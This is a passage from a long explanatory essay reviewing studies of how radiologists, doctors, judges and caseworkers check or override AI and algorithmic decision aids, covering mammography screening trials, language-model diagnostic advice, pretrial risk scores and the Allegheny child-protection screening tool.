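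The "normal" tags give more direct evidence of whether radiologists catch the AI's errors. In the AI group, 154,891 scans had the tag. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of the women with tagged scans and found 20 cancers that the AI had missed. About 1% of these recalls found cancer, so overriding the tag was worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. In a simulation where nobody read the tagged scans, the programme still detected 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group, with 15% fewer recalls.

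The AI's "normal" tag may also have made radiologists less watchful. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged scans in the AI group, compared with 2.3 per 10,000 in the comparison group among scans that the AI also considered normal. These are raw figures based on only 45 cancers, and the two groups differed in other ways. Still, the median reading time was 16 seconds for a tagged scan and 30 seconds for one with no AI verdict. A programme that wants radiologists to catch cancers the AI misses should monitor both the detection rate and the reading time for tagged scans.

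### The Swedish trial

Sweden's MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's selection problem by assigning women to groups at random. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) studied how AI affects interval cancers. These matter more to patients than the number of tumours found at screening, because a programme can find more tumours just by detecting some that would never have caused harm.

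The trial included 105,934 women, half of whom had standard double reading. For the other half, according to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women compared with 93.

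*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) describes this as a 12% reduction. But a difference of 11 women could easily be chance, and Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to establish that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard reading. The results met that standard, and an earlier analysis found that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, AI-supported reading also caught a larger share of cancers at screening than the 73.8% that standard reading caught, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. This is strong evidence that a programme can safely replace much of its double reading with AI and a single radiologist.

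### Better results without caught errors

None of this shows that the Swedish radiologists caught the AI's errors. Suppose 100 women in a programme have cancer. Radiologists alone find 74, and the AI alone would find 80. If the radiologists start using the AI and recall exactly the women it flags, the programme finds 80, six more than before, even though the radiologists catch none of the AI's 20 misses. The programme would also find 80 if they caught five of those misses and wrongly dismissed five cancers that the AI had flagged.

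MASAI, like Skitka's flight simulator experiment, measured what the aid adds to people's performance. A screening programme could measure what radiologists add to the AI by counting the cancers they found on scans where the AI saw nothing suspicious, and the interval cancers that later appeared among women whose scans both had cleared. PRAIM reported 20 cancers of the first kind, but without a count of the second, nobody can tell whether the radiologists caught most of the AI's misses or a small fraction.

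Override rates from hospitals can't show how carefully radiologists check an AI's findings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at an American hospital system that was introducing an AI tool. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully.

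Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who did this for 8% of alerts and those who did it for 45% both agreed with 81% of the clots the AI reported, although the first group seems to have bypassed the alerts and the second to have inspected them. Repeat scans settle few of the disagreements between radiologists and the AI, because under 4% of patients had one within 30 days, and a clot missing from the repeat scan may have cleared with treatment.

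### Finding polyps after routine use of AI

A radiologist or other doctor who relies on AI for months may become worse at finding what the AI misses. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the video screen, in a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others.

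The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

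The study is observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did 1,382 eligible colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioning against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

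The results on days with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without help a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the patients had stayed the same and the doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill, detection with AI should probably have been higher than 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that exposure to AI lowers performance on AI-free days, which would make AI look more helpful in such trials than it is.

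A change in attention is a more plausible explanation for the decline than Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use, because three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software may become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the loss might be quick to reverse, but it would still matter while the AI is on, because the doctor has to find the growths it doesn't mark.

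The evidence is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal" that doctors can learn from working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order. Testing every doctor without AI after each period would separate the effect of AI from changes in the patients.

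## Doctors using advice from language models

Advice from a language model is harder to check than an AI's mark on a medical image, where a radiologist can look at the marked area again. A doctor types in a patient's symptoms and test results, and the model replies with a likely diagnosis, some alternatives, the reasons for each and what to do next. One sentence may be wrong while the rest is sound, or the right diagnosis may be missing. To find such errors, the doctor may have to work through the case again from the start, even though the advice was meant to save that work.

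Advice from language models is also harder to score. A doctor may accept the model's diagnosis but reject the drug it recommends, so a single override rate means little. Researchers usually have other doctors grade the whole answer instead.

*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the advice deserves, though none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

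### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Some systems cite sources, which could let a doctor check the advice without redoing the diagnosis. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to what it finds. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

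When physicians started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, those who saw no support for CORA's answer in its citations kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported it did so in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Still, physicians often missed the error even after reading the sources.

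### Errors inserted into ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from.

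Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those offered advice with inserted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did no harm in the three cases without them, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

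The physicians who received the errors may still have been a real check. They gave the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If each inserted error made ChatGPT's first choice wrong, a physician who accepted every recommendation would have been right in at most 50% of cases. But the aid was wrong half the time, which gave the physicians many chances to improve on it. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

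Newer models have not removed the problem. In a follow-up trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training again received recommendations that contained errors in three of six cases. Those who also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy and, for each recommendation, a rating derived from three other models scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

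### Doctors with a model and the model alone

An early trial suggested that doctors gained almost nothing from using a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

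Doctors now seem to gain much more from language models' advice, but they usually still do worse than the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists in France, to diagnose complex kidney cases without a list of answers to choose from. Participants without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

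Most of the shortfall came from doctors not taking good advice. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctor corrected the answer in only 85. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so this result may overstate how well the doctors resisted bad advice.

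Two other trials had mixed results. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT-4 to work through cases with doctors. Bentegeac and colleagues report that doctors scored 85% and 82% with two ways of using it, compared with 75% for conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), however, students with a model did better than both unaided students and the model alone. The pattern that Goh and colleagues found is therefore common, but it does not always occur.

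The best models can be much more accurate than doctors. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared them on primary care cases. Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for its choice of tests and examinations, while doctors scored 66.9. Graders judged 4.7% of Opus's answers poor or very poor, compared with 20.7% of the doctors'. A clinic's choice of model also matters, since Gemini scored 72.1 for tests and graders judged 14.0% of its answers poor or very poor.

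### Reviewing a model that is more accurate than the doctor

Suppose a doctor alone gets 70% of diagnoses right, a model gets 90%, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, the doctor is right and the model wrong in 70, while the model is right and the doctor wrong in 270. When exactly one of them is right, it is the doctor only 21% of the time. If *d* is the doctor's accuracy and *a* the model's, the doctor's share is

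*d*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*d*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *d*)].

For a doctor who stays at 70%, the share falls quickly as the model improves:

| Model's accuracy | Only the doctor right, per 1,000 cases | Only the model right, per 1,000 cases | Doctor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 210 | 210 | 50% |
| 80% | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| 90% | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 95% | 35 | 285 | 11% |
| 99% | 7 | 297 | 2% |

Even these figures overstate how well the doctor does if the doctor and the model tend to get the same hard cases wrong. When wrongly overriding the model does as much harm as wrongly accepting its advice, more than 50% of overrides must be correct for overriding to help. A doctor who overrides the model at every disagreement falls below that threshold, and so does harm, once the model is more accurate than they are.

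The physicians in the CORA experiment were more selective, but still did worse than CORA alone. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians' final answers were right in 608. Compared with accepting all of CORA's answers, the physicians' review avoided 31 mistakes but added 67. CORA's advice raised the physicians' accuracy by nearly 12 points, which still left it about five points below CORA's own.

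A missing citation was a useful warning sign, but too weak to justify overriding CORA. Among cases where exactly one of the two first answers was right, CORA was right in 50 and the physician in 25 when the physician saw no supporting source. When a source seemed to support CORA, the counts were 121 and 23.

A doctor's best reason to override a model is information the model lacks. If the model is right with probability *a*, and wrongly overriding it is as harmful as wrongly following it, a new fact justifies an override only if it is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right. This threshold is nine for a model that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. A symptom already in the notes is not new information, but an unmistakable finding from a physical examination might exceed even the higher threshold.

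In most of these experiments the doctor and the model read the same text, so the doctor had no information that the model lacked. Review might add more in a clinic, where the doctor can see and question the patient, but the model might also do worse there. Goh and colleagues point out that clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in the study's cases, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

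### A model that interrupts only when it sees a problem

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, clinicians decide before they see a language model's advice. Most are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. As they fill in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends it to GPT-4o in the background. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but may leave the decision unchanged.

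A clinician who receives an alert has to judge one objection to a plan they already understand, instead of searching a whole diagnosis for mistakes. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. She received a yellow alert from GPT-4o to check his heart because his heart rate was high. Through her stethoscope she heard a whoosh, which was evidence GPT-4o did not have, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

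Without an alert, the clinician still has to find any mistakes alone, and may take the green tick as clearance. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), independent physicians rated the records. They found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the tool last marked the treatment red, and in 33.6% of those where it last marked it green. Errors were therefore less common after a green tick, but the tick did not reliably mean that the treatment was right.

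Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, though their two groups add up to 39,579. The physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Calculated from the published figures, the diagnostic error rate was roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 34.5% without, and the treatment error rate was roughly 49% with it and 57% without. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without.

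OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians rated visits from written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes instead of better care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than expected by chance.

The tool had much less effect in the first month, when treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits. The rate was about the same for colleagues without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach clinicians, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and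 stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians also began to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them. The share of visits in which the tool's first rating of any part of the visit was red fell from 45% to 35%.

Rewarding clinicians for clearing alerts makes sense only if the alerts are usually right. Penda's staff had reviewed the alerts and thought they were usually right. With a worse model, the same incentives could have led clinicians to follow bad advice.

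Patients did not measurably benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the tool. Its main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients with the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

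The trial gives better evidence about how clinicians handled the alerts. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4%. They had not examined the patients, so they may have missed good reasons for ignoring an alert. Even so, disuse looks like a bigger problem here than automation bias.

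Asking clinicians to decide first does not ensure that they choose well between their own plan and the model's. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a model. Physicians at the clinics saw the same patients and assessed both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. But they followed advice that matched the physician's decision only slightly more often than advice that did not, and on average their plans came no closer to the physicians'.

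## Judges and pretrial risk scores

When a judge sends someone to jail before trial, nobody ever finds out whether that person would have come back to court if released. Doctors can at least learn about a missed cancer, though it may take years. The missing outcomes make it unusually hard to tell whether judges correct a decision aid's errors or add their own.

### The decision and the score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge can release the defendant until trial on a promise to return, sometimes with conditions such as supervision or drug treatment. The judge can also demand money bail or order detention. Defendants who can't pay the bail stay in jail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the legal aim as the lowest bail that will ensure the defendant appears in court and the public is safe. Judges often have only a few minutes to decide.

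A pretrial risk score predicts whether a defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 counties use, adds up points for age and criminal history. It does not use race or gender. (A new arrest is an imperfect measure of new crime, since police miss many offenders and arrest some innocent people.)

Somebody has to choose the cutoff score above which the aid recommends bail or detention, and that choice depends on how much risk the public should accept. Two counties with different cutoffs could give opposite recommendations for the same defendant with the same score.

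### Missing outcomes

Suppose an aid recommends releasing 1,000 defendants. The judge releases 900 of them and detains the other 100. Of the 900, 90 (10%) miss court or are arrested again, which researchers call *pretrial misconduct*. To evaluate the 100 overrides, an analyst needs to know how many of those defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

The analyst might assume that the 100 detained defendants were like the 900 released, and credit the judge with ten correct overrides. But the court's records would look the same if the true number were 40 because the judge noticed real warning signs, or five because the judge reacted to something irrelevant, such as a defendant's manner. Five would be worse than the result of detaining 100 people at random.

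Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and what a study assumes about them can decide its result. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared 62 bail judges with an algorithm under two extreme assumptions: that every detained defendant would have committed misconduct, and that none would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption. Scores used in child protection have a similar problem.

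The gap also affects how judges are held to account. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can prove that a person the judge jailed would have caused no trouble.

### Kentucky's 2011 reform

Kentucky already had a risk score when its legislature changed the bail rules in June 2011. Before the change, a court employee interviewed the defendant, added up the points and phoned a judge, but did not always tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The reform required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override this recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

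The new cutoff was far more lenient than existing practice. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4, instead of 14, would have matched what judges already did.

Judges changed their practice only partly after the reform, and much of the change did not last. A 2018 study by law professor Megan Stevenson, reported by The Intercept (2020), found that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

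Albright examined how much of the initial change came from the recommendation itself rather than the score. She used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the score was calculated the same way throughout. High-risk defendants got no recommendation before or after the reform, so she used them as a comparison group. Relative to them, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%. Judges therefore still demanded money or ordered detention in roughly half of the cases where the state recommended otherwise.

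Some of that rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law made them consider it. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had none of the risk factors, even though judges could learn almost nothing new about them from the score.

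### The cost to the judge of a lenient error

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation gives the judge cover. In her model, a judge demands money bail when

*pM* > *qD*,

where *p* is the chance of misconduct if the judge is lenient, *M* is the cost to the judge's reputation if that happens, *q* is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *D* is the cost to the judge of jailing someone.

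Suppose *q* is 50%, *D* is 1 and *M* is 10. The judge demands bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 5%. Now the legislature recommends leniency, so the judge can blame the legislature if a release goes wrong. If that halves *M* to 5, the judge tolerates a risk of up to 10%. More people go home, although the judge's estimate of each person's risk has not changed.

The Kentucky results fit this model, but they would also fit judges who felt they ought to do what the legislature asked. Albright's data end in mid-2013, so they can't show why the effect later faded.

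A recommendation to detain should have the opposite effect, because a judge who ignores it takes more of the blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) provides some evidence of this from elections. Just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Agreement returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. A court that saw only the rise in agreement might have mistaken it for growing trust in the algorithm.

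### The Dane County experiment

The Kentucky figures show how much judges' decisions changed, but not whether judges made fewer mistakes. An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, was designed to test this. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation, and withheld both in the others. The judge chose between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

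In an early analysis, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did next. There were hints that it led to less harsh decisions for women and stricter ones for high-risk men. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, then analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the experiment. Their counts give these results:

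| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Aid recommended cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Aid recommended signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge chose cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 points. It made the judge stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, so the overall use of cash bail barely changed. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the wider research, concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

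Randomisation also lets researchers compare errors without knowing what the people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Suppose judges see the score in one half of the experiment but not the other, and each half has 1,000 cases. Both halves should contain about the same number of people who would miss court on a signature bond. If 150 people on signature bonds miss court when the score is hidden and 140 when it is shown, then judges who saw the score must have given cash bail to about ten more people who would have missed court. If the number of people on signature bonds who come to court falls from 600 to 580, those judges also gave cash bail to about 20 more people who would have come without it. Showing the score would then have prevented about ten errors and caused about 20.

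In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between the judge alone and the judge with the score. This held for missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime.

### The judge compared with the score alone

No defendant in the experiment had bail set by the score alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate a useful range for how well the score would have done. This was possible because the missing outcomes were mainly for defendants whom the judge gave cash bail against the aid's recommendation, at most 9.4% of cases.

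Following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, whether or not the judge saw the score. When the researchers counted only new violent crime as misconduct, following the score alone would also have led to significantly more errors overall. By that measure the judge was a real check on the aid, even though the aid did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. In most of the medical trials, by contrast, the model improved the doctors' decisions, and the doctors did worse than the model.

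The comparison between the judge and the risk score depends on how bad needless cash bail is relative to the outcome it is meant to prevent. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favoured the judge only if one needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent crime, it favoured the judge if needless bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as the crime. Below those values the result was unclear, and the evidence did not favour the score at any value. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results mainly to illustrate their method.

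They also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide the same cases from the information used to calculate the score. It too was harsher than the judge and imposed more needless bail. Much stronger models now exist, but they would still have only the few facts that go into the score.

The aid in Dane County may have done badly because its cutoff was too strict, even if its score ranked defendants well. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge chose it in about 25%. A higher cutoff might have prevented many of the needless bail recommendations, and we can't tell from this comparison whether the judge would still have done better.

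### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the cutoff by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm's designers only in strictness would do exactly as well as the algorithm, so only a judge who ranks defendants differently can do better or worse.

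One study covered 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm recommended whether to release or detain defendants before trial. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this figure is less certain (standard error 14 points).

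The comparison with random release is plausible because the judges seem to have detained people who were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct. That number is very rough, because a small error in the 14.7% changes it a lot. If it is approximately right, the judges were like the one in the earlier example who detained 100 people and was right about five.

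### Assumptions behind the result

The result depends on how Angelova and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes. Judges in the city worked rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time were assigned to judges in a way that was close to random. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released nearly everyone and others about 70%. If judges who release 90% of a group and judges who release 98% both see about 14% misconduct, releasing the whole group would probably give about 14% too. The researchers drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for groups of defendants below different risk-score cutoffs to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each release rate.

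The method requires three things to be true:

- The assignment of judges to cases really is as good as random, once the shift and time are taken into account.
- The line continues in the same way up to 100%.
- The judges' only legitimate aim is to prevent misconduct among the people they release.

The second assumption looks fairly safe, because at the lower risk scores at least one judge usually released everyone, so the line did not have to be extended far. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed either the best or the worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The third assumption is more controversial.

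### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's results in the first half of the period helped predict that judge's results in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

The better judges overrode recommendations about as often as the others did, and they overrode similar recommendations for defendants with similar records. The two groups also did not differ in experience, political affiliation or whether they had a law degree. Only a background in law enforcement predicted performance, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

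The better and weaker judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The report on each defendant included details such as an address, a phone number and any signs of danger noted by court staff. The weaker judges were harsher on people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, which did predict it. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

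The weaker judges relied more on money bail, and the better ones on supervision and on conditions related to drugs and alcohol. The better judges may therefore have prevented some misconduct instead of just predicting it.

The weaker judges also overreacted to individual cases. After they heard a case in which a defendant already on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate did not measurably change after such cases. One defendant's arrest is almost no help in predicting what the next defendant will do, and it was usually a different judge who had released the person arrested.

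The estimates for individual judges, even with an average of about 600 cases each, are too imprecise to identify reliably which judges should be free to override the algorithm and which should have to follow it. Override rates would not help, because the better judges and the others had similar rates. Training judges to ignore missing phone numbers and to consider whether a defendant can afford bail looks more practical, though the study did not test it.

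### When courts want more than low risk

One objection to all these comparisons is that courts are supposed to do more than minimise misconduct. A jailed defendant can lose a job or a home, and a judge may reasonably think that avoiding that is worth some risk. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who wrote "Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough To Justify Jail" for general readers, ask how much risk justifies the harm of jailing someone. *Researchers studied the costs and benefits of pretrial detention* summarises their work.

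Angelova and colleagues' figures imply that about 29% of the defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's recommendation went on to commit misconduct, and 71% did not. Whether these overrides were worthwhile on average depends on how the harm of releasing someone who commits misconduct compares with the good of releasing someone who does not. If the two are equal, the break-even precision (the share of released defendants who must avoid misconduct for the good to equal the harm) is 50%, and the overrides were worthwhile. If the harm is four times as great, the break-even precision is 80%, and the same overrides did more harm than good.

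This does not justify the decisions of judges who did worse than the algorithm, because comparing them at the same release rate already allows for disagreement about how many people to release. If a judge wants to release 90% of defendants to protect their jobs and families, the algorithm could also release 90%, with less misconduct.

The objection is stronger when it concerns which people to release. A judge might free a single parent and detain someone with a slightly lower risk score who has no children. This choice raises expected misconduct without changing the release rate, so Angelova and colleagues would count it as a lack of skill. They reply that the law in this city lets bail judges consider a defendant's circumstances only as evidence of the risk of misconduct. They also checked whether other aims could explain the result. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost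 to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so the less accurate judges were probably not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

These checks can't rule out every other aim, since court data may not record, for example, that a defendant is caring for a sick relative. A judge who releases someone for that reason may be breaking the bail rules, but is not necessarily bad at predicting misconduct. At sentencing, the law allows judges to pursue several aims, and Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method hard to apply there. A court that wanted to measure review in such cases would need judges to record why they overrode each recommendation, in more detail than Kentucky's "flight risk". It could then compare the overrides based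 on risk with what defendants did, and check whether the others served an aim that the law allows.

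## Caseworkers using scores in public services

When someone reports that a family is neglecting a child, the local agency has to decide whether to investigate. If it doesn't investigate, it may never learn whether the child was in danger. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault gave researchers an unusual way to study how hotline staff use a risk score to make this decision.

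### The Allegheny hotline

Child-protection hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. It combines county records on everyone named in a report, such as earlier child-protection cases and time in jail, into a score from 1 to 20. The score predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. Race is not an input. If a report involves several children, staff see only the highest score.

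The score matters mainly for reports of neglect, because state law requires the county to investigate alleged abuse. A call screener takes the report, looks through the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. When the score is 18 or higher and a child is 16 or under, the screen shows a "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and a supervisor must explicitly approve dismissing the report. Under a "Low Risk Protocol", the default is not to investigate, but staff need no approval to depart from it. Supervisors override these defaults "regularly", according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's human services department.

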